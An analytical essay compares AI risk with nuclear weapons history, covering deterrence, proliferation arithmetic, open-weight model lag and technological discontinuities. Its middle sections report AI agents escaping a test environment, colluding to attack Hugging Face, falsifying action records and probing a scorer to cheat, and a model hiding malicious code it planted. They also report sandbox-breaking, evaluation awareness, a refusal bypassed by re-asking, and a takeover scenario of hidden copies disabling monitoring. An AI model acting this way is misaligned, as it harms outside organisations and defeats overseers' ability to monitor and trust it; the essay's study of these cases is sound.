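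Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the strongest position, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers can't choose exactly what an AI system will pursue, because they grow it through training instead of designing it part by part. They argue that a superintelligence could kill people without hating them, just because it had a use for the land, energy and materials that people need.

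These arguments imply that much of what has prevented nuclear war would not restrain AI agents. Leaders fear retaliation because they have cities, families and power to lose, and fear of dying gave everyone on B-59 a reason to hesitate. An AI agent may have nothing comparable to lose, and one that can copy itself to other computers is hard to threaten. Conscience also restrains people, since some would refuse to kill millions even at no risk to themselves.

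The argument is sound about deterrence but less convincing about conscience. A system that can't feel fear also can't panic, and fear and exhaustion were part of the danger on B-59. Training might also give an agent firmer scruples than most soldiers have. Whether an agent would show more restraint than a person depends on how the particular system behaves. AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 percent of simulated crises. That is not reassuring, but it is weak evidence of what the models would do with real weapons, because no lives were at stake in the simulations.

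### The reply that AI is a tool

Opponents of this argument say that talk of AI "deciding" anything hides who is responsible. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued for years that AI systems are artefacts, and that responsibility should stay with the people who choose to build and use them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that people will be able to control powerful AI systems, as they do other dangerous machines. On this view, people are responsible when an AI agent breaks into a computer, just as a driver who leaves the handbrake off is responsible when the lorry rolls downhill.

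This seems right as a claim about responsibility. A company that runs a dangerous system carelessly should answer for the damage, and calling the system an agent shouldn't excuse the company. But a forecaster needs to know whether anyone has to *choose* the harm before it happens. Every catastrophe involving technology traces back to somebody's decision, even if only the decision to invent the technology. In 1979 and 1983, it helped that a person at the end of the process could look at the evidence and refuse to go on. When an agent acts within seconds while its developers are asleep, no one is in that position, even if the developers are to blame for everything that follows.

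The reply is stronger on motives. A reader commenting on the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents attacked an outside company in July 2026, wondered whether "rogue agency" was the best description, since the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their task and found that hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped. That explanation doesn't require them to have hated people or wanted power. But it is close to what Hinton fears, because in his argument the trouble also starts with an ordinary goal.

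### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software in a closed environment when its agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

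OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 later joined the attack. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack began soon took part.

The agents appear to have been trying mainly to pass the test. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents that received them looked for ways to cheat. They soon found how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to check their methods. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had not switched on that check.

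Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway, partly because they thought it would help the others. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also developed ways to falsify the records of their actions, mainly to deceive the scorer, and rarely seemed interested in deceiving people.

OpenAI took about a week to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Many of the agents stopped running on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face cut off the agents' access the next day. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face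 as a worried customer on 17 July, and didn't find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

This is good evidence that release without a human decision is possible. Nobody at OpenAI ordered the attack, wanted it or knew about it while it was happening, but people made it more likely by setting a hacking test with impossible tasks and running the models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release publicly. Better choices might have prevented the incident, but once the agents were running, nobody could have refused as Arkhipov did.

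One agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong singled out this case, and some wanted the agent's name published so that people could honour it. The refusal shows that training can produce something that works like conscience, but it had little effect on the outcome because hundreds of other agents carried on. Arkhipov's refusal on B-59, by contrast, was enough to prevent the launch because his consent was required.

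The same readers had serious complaints about the investigation. OpenAI chose the dates, agreed to only seven questions, and could remove confidential information. The investigators couldn't query the main model, and to read most of the records they relied on another OpenAI model, which had played a minor part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues disclose all of this and say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. The basic facts are probably reliable, since OpenAI had no obvious reason to exaggerate them. But the investigation can't show how often such behaviour occurs, because the seven questions didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

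### How often agents exceed their instructions

Other incidents from the same summer suggest that this was not unique to OpenAI. In late July, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave several models a hacking challenge with access to the real internet. In 10 of 122 attempts, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

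In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to spread malicious code through a public software project. The Record reports that when a member of the public spotted the code, the agent removed the evidence, claimed that the code had been included by accident and arranged fake endorsements. In the technical paper, which Willison quotes, the institute says the attempts failed and that it knows of no real harm. The institute is unsure how far the model recognised that the people were real. If the model thought they were part of the exercise, it was more confused about its situation than indifferent to others, but a confused agent can do just as much damage.

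Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers a similar problem in tests run by an outside partner, where Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission in four cases. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected the tests to the real internet. These cases fit the accident route better than the route of unintended aims, since the agents were attacking what they had been told was a practice target.

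The frequency of such behaviour depends heavily on what is counted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports it in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs in the British test, or about one in five. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity, it found the four known incidents and no others as bad, or about one in 120 million. Neither figure is a useful base rate for catastrophe, because the agents in the British test had a hacking task, an open connection and no safeguards, while in most of the 481 million transcripts the models probably had little opportunity to do harm.

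Newer models may be better behaved. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed environment for running software safely, and tested how often its models would break the sandbox's rules. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the test scenarios, while Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding flaws in software, so greater ability doesn't always bring worse behaviour.

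But 3.1 percent is still high for a system that people use constantly. If the chance were the same in every task and the tasks were independent, an agent would break the rules at least once in 100 tasks with a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.031)^100 ≈ 96 percent

The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because Anthropic designed the scenarios to tempt the model. But it could be higher than the tests suggest if the model behaves better when it notices that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a LessWrong post by cheema (2026), notes that in 43 percent of a separate set of behavioural tests, a judge found signs that Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has published little about whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how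 much, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

Nobody died in any of these incidents. The agents at OpenAI were trying to raise a test score, and they obtained data and control of some computers. This was serious for the companies involved, but very far from killing millions of people. The Trinity test in 1945 demonstrated an enormous capacity for harm, and a few people tightly controlled whether it would be used. The AI systems in the 2026 incidents acted without such control, but nobody has shown that they could do anywhere near as much harm as a nuclear weapon.

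Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She fears that agents will first keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. They would then recruit newer models and disable the monitoring, while the company handed them more and more of its work. Once governments and armies depended on the same systems, the agents could seize power by force. In late August she expected that within about six months agents would be capable of the first step, though not necessarily of the rest.

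The attack on Hugging Face makes that first step more believable. Hundreds of agents cooperated for days without their developer noticing, and Cotra observes that they weren't trying very hard to hide from people. The attack provides much less evidence about the later steps, which require agents to keep a common aim for months or years, survive any investigation, and gain control of something that can kill on a large scale. An agent with a modest capacity for harm could still cause a great many deaths by setting off a war, but people would again be the ones deciding to fire.

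## Who can hold the technology: states, companies or anyone

In every nuclear crisis so far, very few people could have fired a weapon. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and a small group of leaders and officers controls them in each. If the weapons had been as easy to get as rifles, the 81 years since Nagasaki would probably have gone very differently, even if most owners had been restrained. A forecaster who takes comfort from those years therefore needs to know how much the absence of nuclear attacks depended on the small number of holders, and whether AI will also have few holders.

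### Why the bomb stayed rare

The hard part of building a nuclear weapon is getting the material. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and weapon designers usually want about 90 percent. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves almost identically in chemical reactions, so engineers have to separate the two by a difference in mass of little more than 1 percent. One pass through a filter or centrifuge separates them only slightly, so a plant has to repeat the step many times. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so a country has to make it by irradiating uranium in a reactor, then extract it by remote control because the used fuel is lethally radioactive.

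The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its roughly $2 billion on Oak Ridge and Hanford, the sites that made the uranium and plutonium. One of the Oak Ridge buildings was half a mile long. Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs, received about 4 percent of the money.

Plants like these are hard to hide. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency weigh nuclear material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. But they missed a large secret programme that Iraq ran until its defeat in 1991, and Iran's centrifuge plant at Natanz was not publicly known until an opposition group exposed it in 2002. Centrifuge plants are also much smaller than wartime Oak Ridge. Even so, a government that wants a bomb still has to run a large, specialised operation for years while other governments look for it.

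### The secret lasted four years

Secrecy did much less than scarcity to keep the bomb rare. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb about six weeks before the Trinity test. Theodore Hall, another physicist there, separately passed on information about the same design. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence analysts had thought the first Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953.

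The philosopher Nick Bostrom, citing the historian David Holloway, writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that the Soviet effort would have succeeded within another year or two even without spies. Perfect security at Los Alamos might therefore have gained the United States two years.

By the 1960s, newly qualified physicists could design a nuclear bomb. In 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, hired a few with no weapons experience and asked them to design one from published sources. They produced a credible design in under three years. Only five countries had tested a nuclear weapon by then, so something other than not knowing how to design one must have held the others back.

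A trained AI model is a file of numbers, which someone can copy while leaving the original in place. In this respect it is more like the information Klaus Fuchs passed to the Soviet Union than like uranium, which is a reason to doubt that AI will stay in few hands.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 there were at most seven, including Israel, which has never confirmed that it has the bomb, and India, which had tested a device the year before. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) counted only nine. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the warheads they inherited from the Soviet Union.

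Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and said this might happen "unless we are successful", so he was describing a danger he hoped to prevent. But the forecast was also wrong because most of the dozens of countries that became able to build a bomb decided not to. Japan and Germany have the engineers and the money, and their reasons for abstaining include alliances, treaties and public opinion. The scarcity of material better explains why no terrorist group is believed ever to have had a bomb.

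Forecasters who apply the nuclear precedent to AI should be wary of assuming that everyone who can get a dangerous capability will want it. But the precedent is less reassuring when individuals could hold the capability, because nobody negotiates treaties with them.

### "Easy nukes"

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had not required scarce material. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. In Bostrom's hypothetical, Szilard also discovers that anyone could set one off by passing a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

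In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he couldn't have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government had banned nuclear physics, the physicists who lost their jobs would have speculated about the reason, and some would have guessed correctly. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might have tried to confiscate glass and batteries. Bostrom expects that people would still have destroyed many more, out of hatred, for ransom, under a delusion or just to see what would happen. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Even if they were a tiny fraction of humanity, there would be hundreds of them able to build a nuclear weapon.

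In Bostrom's argument, a more destructive weapon can be harder to make and still pose the same risk. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, he thinks most cities might escape destruction. If the same five people could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a similarly severe economic collapse.

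The story is invented, and real nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make, so the story can't show that an easy weapon of this kind exists. Bostrom treats whether one exists as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that none does.

### How risk grows with the number of holders

The arithmetic behind the thought experiment is short. Suppose there are *n* holders, and each has a chance *p* of releasing the weapon in a given year, whatever the others do. The chance that a single holder refrains is 1 − p, and the chance that all of them refrain is (1 − p)^n. So the yearly chance of at least one release is

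1 − (1 − p)^n

| Yearly chance per holder | 9 holders | 100 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 9.5% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.009% | 0.1% | 9.5% |

The history of nuclear weapons only weakly constrains *p*. The nine countries with the bomb have held it for a combined total of roughly 500 years since Nagasaki, all without a release. The 3/n shortcut gives an upper bound of about 0.6 percent per holder per year. If the true figure were 0.1 percent, there would be a 61 percent chance of no release over those 500 years. But if a hundred equally restrained states had held the bomb for all 81 years, the chance of no release would have been about 1 in 3,300. On that assumption, avoiding a release depended heavily on the small number of holders. If *p* were only 0.001 percent, even a hundred holders would have had a 92 percent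 chance of no release, and the data can't distinguish between these two values of *p*.

The record of airline pilots gives a rough idea of how often individuals who are able to kill many people choose to do so. Several hundred thousand pilots could deliberately crash a plane full of passengers, and very few have. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Investigators have attributed only a handful of airliner crashes this century to pilots who intended them, which suggests a yearly chance per pilot of about one in a million or less. At one in a million, the chance of at least one attack each year would be negligible among nine holders of a technology but 63 percent among a million. Airlines screen their pilots, so the rate among unscreened people could be higher.

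The formula is inaccurate when holders influence one another, as nuclear states do. One attack may provoke another. Nine states make 36 possible pairs of enemies and a hundred make 4,950, so if the danger comes from quarrels between pairs, it could grow about 138-fold while the number of holders grows 11-fold. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in 1981, that states behave more carefully once their neighbours can retaliate, in which case *p* would fall as *n* rose. His argument applies only to holders with cities to lose, which excludes lone attackers.

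The risk also depends on whether holders face the same obstacles. Suppose there is an even chance that a weapon never works in untrained hands, so that *p* is zero for everybody, and an even chance that *p* is 0.2 percent. The average is still 0.1 percent, and the risk from nine holders hardly changes, but the risk from 10,000 holders drops from near certainty to 50 percent. AI misuse may be similar, since lack of a single laboratory skill could stop nearly every would-be attacker. If a new model then supplied that skill, they would all gain it at about the same time.

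### Chips compared with uranium

The most advanced AI systems seem at first as hard to acquire as nuclear weapons, because training one takes tens of thousands of specialised chips. Few firms can supply these chips, according to Horowitz and Kahn's essay in AI Frontiers. Nvidia dominates their design, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch manufacturer, ASML.

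In their 2024 paper *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues compared chips with uranium. They argued that governments could use chips to govern AI because large clusters are detectable, sellers can refuse a buyer, officials can count the chips, and the supply chain is concentrated. Much of this is also true of enriched uranium. But they also recognised that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability, and that a small specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, might be dangerous without a large cluster. Bomb designers can also find ways to use less uranium, but physics sets a minimum, and nobody knows of a comparable minimum for AI.

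Horowitz and Kahn are more sceptical. They point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese firms to eventually learn to make equivalent chips. They also note that companies have a commercial reason to make their models widely available. Governments have never had to sell nuclear weapons to the public to recover the cost of developing them.

Both papers are mostly about who can train a leading model, but far more people can obtain one. A thief or an employee could copy the trained parameters, and a model with a trillion of them fits on a portable drive. A rival could imitate the model by training a new one on its answers, a technique called distillation. The developer could also publish the parameters. Running a model that size still takes several expensive chips, but renting them costs a tiny fraction of what training did.

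### How far behind open-weight models are

The best available measure of this spread is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. Researchers calculate the lag by finding when a closed model first matched the best open-weight model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figures, using a different index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind publicly available closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Raschka points out that the true lag could be longer, because AI companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

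Open-weight models lag further behind the frontier in hacking, where more of the danger lies. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AISI in July 2026, puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In one test, models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, got as far as the best Claude model from seven months earlier, at a little over half the cost. No one was defending the simulated network, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks on well-guarded companies.

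CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but still well short of the strongest closed American models. Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found about the same lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3. These estimates are for hacking and don't measure how far open-weight models lag in designing pathogens.

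The Soviet Union took four years to match the American bomb and then kept its own bombs under guard. Open-weight developers take three to seven months to match leading closed models, and then they put the weights on the internet, where nobody can take them back. AISI explains that a company running a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards, but it loses these options once people have downloaded the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much, because users can often undo it. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got round this just by asking again.

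The lag also depends on developers continuing to publish their models. In August 2026 Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October Barry ranked it the top open-weight model for hacking, so the restriction lasted about two months at most.

### The release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 show how a company can widen access to a model in stages. In April it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

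Anthropic could control its own model but not its competitors'. AISI names two models from that April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, as having unusually large jumps in hacking ability. Epoch AI lists GPT-5.5 as available to outside developers from 23 April. AISI doesn't claim that the two were equally good at hacking, but holding a model back gains less time for defenders if a rival sells something similar.

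On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Within about two months, access to this class of model had expanded from a chosen group to anyone with an account, though the models ran on Anthropic's computers and under its supervision.

A customer who uses a model through a company's safeguards only partly holds the technology, because a catastrophe requires both that the customer attempt one and that the safeguards fail. Suppose a million people use a model and one in 100,000 of them tries to do something catastrophic with it each year, making ten attempts. If every attempt would work without safeguards, at least one success is almost certain. If the safeguards have a 99 percent chance of stopping each attempt, independently of the others, the yearly chance of at least one success falls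 to about 10 percent. That independence is doubtful, since an attacker who finds a way around the safeguards can post it online for the others.

Downloadable models had overtaken Fable 5 by the autumn, at least in general ability. According to Raschka's figures, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 148 days after Fable 5's launch, and the model scored as high as Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. Equal overall scores don't establish equal skill at hacking, but forecasters should probably estimate in months how long a company's safeguards will matter.

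### Company heads who decide alone

Gibbons compares the heads of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic with the American president, who can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. Each company head can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions through people who misuse it, whereas nuclear weapons can kill multitudes in half an hour. Some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's authority to strike first.

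According to a recent *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons also quotes, the nuclear world has "no comparable analog to the public release" of a general and improvable capability. This seems right, and it makes the comparison with the president less close. A president who orders a launch causes deaths directly but doesn't change the number of nuclear powers, whereas a chief executive who publishes a model's weights may harm nobody that day but lets anyone have a copy of what only one company held before.

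Several companies face this choice separately, and the holder formula applies to them as well. If five companies have equally capable models and each has a one in five chance of publishing the weights, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67 percent. The least cautious company decides for everybody, just as one physicist who thinks the ban is a mistake can end the secret in Bostrom's story.

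### Does wide access also spread defences?

Supporters of open models reply that defenders get the same tools as attackers. A nuclear weapon protects its owner from other nuclear weapons only by deterrence, whereas a model that finds flaws in software can help its owner fix them. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

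Delangue has a point about software, where one fix protects everyone who installs it, but users remain exposed until they do. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users, so attackers could use them to find the flaws.

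Wide access lowers the risk only if defences improve by more than attempts multiply. If attempts increase a thousandfold, defences have to stop 99.9 percent of those that would otherwise have succeeded to keep the risk the same. That is achievable for a particular software flaw, because the attack stops working once everyone has the fix. It seems much less likely for a new pathogen. Scientists designed the first Covid-19 vaccines within weeks of seeing the virus's genome, but testing them and beginning to vaccinate the public in Britain and the United States still took about eleven months.

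## Sudden and gradual growth of destructive capability

Defences take time to build, so it matters how much warning people get. Nuclear weapons seemed to come with almost none. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and five years later a single bomb destroyed a city. This is a weaker reason to expect AI to become dangerous just as abruptly than some people think, because the bomb was a leap on only some measures and the cause of its biggest leap has no obvious counterpart in AI.

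### Explosive power per kilogram

*Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies technological progress, compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match the explosive power of one kilogram of each. Explosives took about a thousand years to rise from roughly 0.5 to 2 on this scale, according to the summary in *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020). The Nagasaki bomb reached about 4,500 in 1945.

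To compare this with jumps in other technologies, AI Impacts converts each jump into years of progress at the earlier rate and calls it a discontinuity. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) gives an example. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. That rise of 200 would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

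Explosives had improved by percentages rather than fixed amounts, so the calculation for them uses logarithms:

years of progress = 1,000 × ln(4,500 / 2) / ln(2 / 0.5) ≈ 5,600

These inputs are rounded. AI Impacts gets about 7,000 years from its own data, and still more than 3,000 if it leaves out early gunpowder or assumes a linear trend. If anything, the comparison understates the bomb's advantage, because the bomb's weight includes the casing and machinery, while the older figures cover only the explosive.

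Chemists would never have matched the Nagasaki bomb, because chemical bonds don't hold enough energy. The figure of 7,000 years only shows how badly the old trend failed as a guide once physicists had found a different source of energy.

### Cost and deaths

Early nuclear weapons cost more than conventional explosives for the same energy. On AI Impacts' figures, in 2014 dollars, an additional Nagasaki-type bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT had cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, and ammonium nitrate about $5,600 for the same energy. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs built by 1946 raises the nuclear figure to $111,000.

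This evidence is weak, as AI Impacts says. The price of a nuclear bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asks the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what his cargo cost, and the pilot guesses $25 million. The prices for older explosives cover only the filling, and the rest of the bomb may have cost more. There is also no long series of earlier prices to measure a jump against. But nuclear weapons clearly weren't thousands of times cheaper than older explosives in 1945. The savings came later, and a 2013 American plan for 3,000 weapons works out at very roughly $400 a ton.

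The number of people killed in the deadliest air raids did not jump in August 1945 either. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 American bombers dropped about 1,700 tons of incendiaries on Tokyo. The fires burned some 16 square miles of the city and killed around 100,000 people. Estimates of the deaths at Hiroshima range from about 70,000 to 140,000.

A chart of deaths per bomber would instead show a sudden jump. The Tokyo raid killed about 360 people for each aircraft that dropped bombs, and at Hiroshima one aircraft killed 200 to 400 times as many. The postwar US Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs could have done the same harm to Hiroshima.

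That figure may seem low for a bomb with the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The reason is that a single large explosion wastes much of its energy on whatever is closest. The area that a blast flattens grows only with the two-thirds power of the yield:

15,000^(2/3) ≈ 600

An explosion of 15,000 tons of TNT flattens about 600 times the area that one ton does, not 15,000 times, so comparing bombs by energy exaggerates the jump in destruction. Even so, the Hiroshima bomb weighed less than five tons and could replace 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, an enormous change for an air force that had to carry them across an ocean.

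### Growth after Hiroshima

The most useful measure for forecasting catastrophe is destructive capacity, and the atomic bomb added little to American capacity in August 1945. American bombers had already burned large parts of more than sixty Japanese cities, and the Manhattan Project expected to make only about three bombs a month that autumn.

The next fifteen years changed this completely, as declassified American figures show.

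| End of year | American warheads | Combined yield in megatons |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 |
| 1950 | 299 | about 10 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | about 2,900 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | about 20,500 |

The combined yield grew more than 100,000-fold in 14 years, doubling every ten months on average. Part of this growth came from steady factory production and part from hydrogen bombs, which entered the stockpile in large numbers in the mid-1950s and raised the total about eightfold in 1955 alone. The first hydrogen device had about 700 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, though by the two-thirds rule it would flatten only about 80 times the area. After 1960 the combined yield fell, while the number of American warheads rose to more than 31,000 by 1967.

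Explosive power per kilogram also kept increasing after the first atomic bombs. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, estimates that the best weapons of 1960 were 5 million times as powerful per kilogram as TNT. The Nagasaki bomb improved on chemical explosives by a factor of about 2,250, and the next 15 years of development added another factor of about 1,100. On a logarithmic scale, nearly half of the total increase came after the Nagasaki bomb.

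Sharp changes in the rate of progress often seem to coincide with sudden jumps. Of the 38 trends that AI Impacts studied, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace treats this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a sudden jump is a warning that progress will probably be fast in the following years too. In the nuclear case, progress in those years did far more than the jump itself to make possible a war that could kill hundreds of millions.

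### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts also sought a base rate for leaps like this by looking for discontinuities that were both "large", meaning worth at least a century of earlier progress, and "robust", meaning a clear break from a well-defined trend. Ten events met both criteria, including nuclear weapons, the first pyramid, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables and a German gun that shelled Paris in 1918. Of the 38 trends in the study's detailed tables, 12, or 32 percent, had at least one such discontinuity, and the average rate was about 0.1 percent per trend per year. Grace's summary gives the number of trends as 37 in one place and 38 in another.

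Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts searched for jumps, asked other people to suggest some, and then picked measures that might show them. It therefore offers the results only as a loose upper bound. However, it examined some trends over short periods and may have missed jumps outside them, which would bias the rates downward.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this bias by taking 50 technologies from a general list of the history of technology. In Sempere's judgment 19 of them had a discontinuity and 12 had a big one. Guessing that a third of the big ones would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, Sempere arrived at 4 in 50, or roughly one technology in ten, with a yearly chance of about 1 percent for a technology of the kind that jumps at all. That again gives 0.1 percent a year overall. For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30 percent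 chance that it is that kind of technology and 2 percent a year if so, while admitting that there was nothing principled about the adjustment. On those numbers the chance of a jump within ten years is

0.3 × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 5.5 percent

The two estimates agree more closely than their rough methods would lead one to expect. Sempere worked quickly, relying mostly on Wikipedia entries and personal judgment, and the "third" that links the two studies is a guess. Still, both suggest that a leap on the scale of 1945 is rare, but not extremely so.

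Jumps were much more common in what AI Impacts calls product features, such as the size of a ship, than in measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features averaged two large discontinuities each, and the six trends in product performance had none. Neither of the two AI measures the group studied, chess ratings and errors in recognising images, had a substantial discontinuity. The chess record was so smooth that a point four years ahead of the trend stands out.

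### Critical mass and self-improvement

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons sometimes have a different kind of suddenness in mind. Eliezer Yudkowsky has likened self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, a stack of uranium and graphite in which atoms split and release neutrons that split more atoms. While the pile is small, most neutrons escape and little happens. Past a certain size, the reaction sustains itself. Yudkowsky suggests that AI might likewise improve slowly while people do the improving, then very fast once it is good enough to improve itself.

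Grace points out that the atomic bomb was so much more powerful than earlier explosives because nuclear forces store vastly more energy than chemical bonds do, with nothing in between for engineers to discover first. Chain reactions do not explain the jump, since chemical explosives also work by chain reactions and improved slowly for a thousand years. Grace sees no obvious counterpart in AI to the gap between chemical and nuclear energy.

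Grace argues that critical mass explains only a tiny part of the jump in destructive power, even if it ruled out small nuclear weapons and so forced the first one to be large. Nobody knew fission existed until 1938. Even if bombs had grown smoothly from then until 1945, each year would have brought about a thousand years' worth of progress at the earlier rate.

So the history of explosives is poor evidence for an abrupt leap in AI, and the critical-mass comparison has to stand on its own merits. It does at least make a precise claim. Let *k* be the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. If *k* is below 1, every chain dies out, and one starting fission leads in total to

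1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

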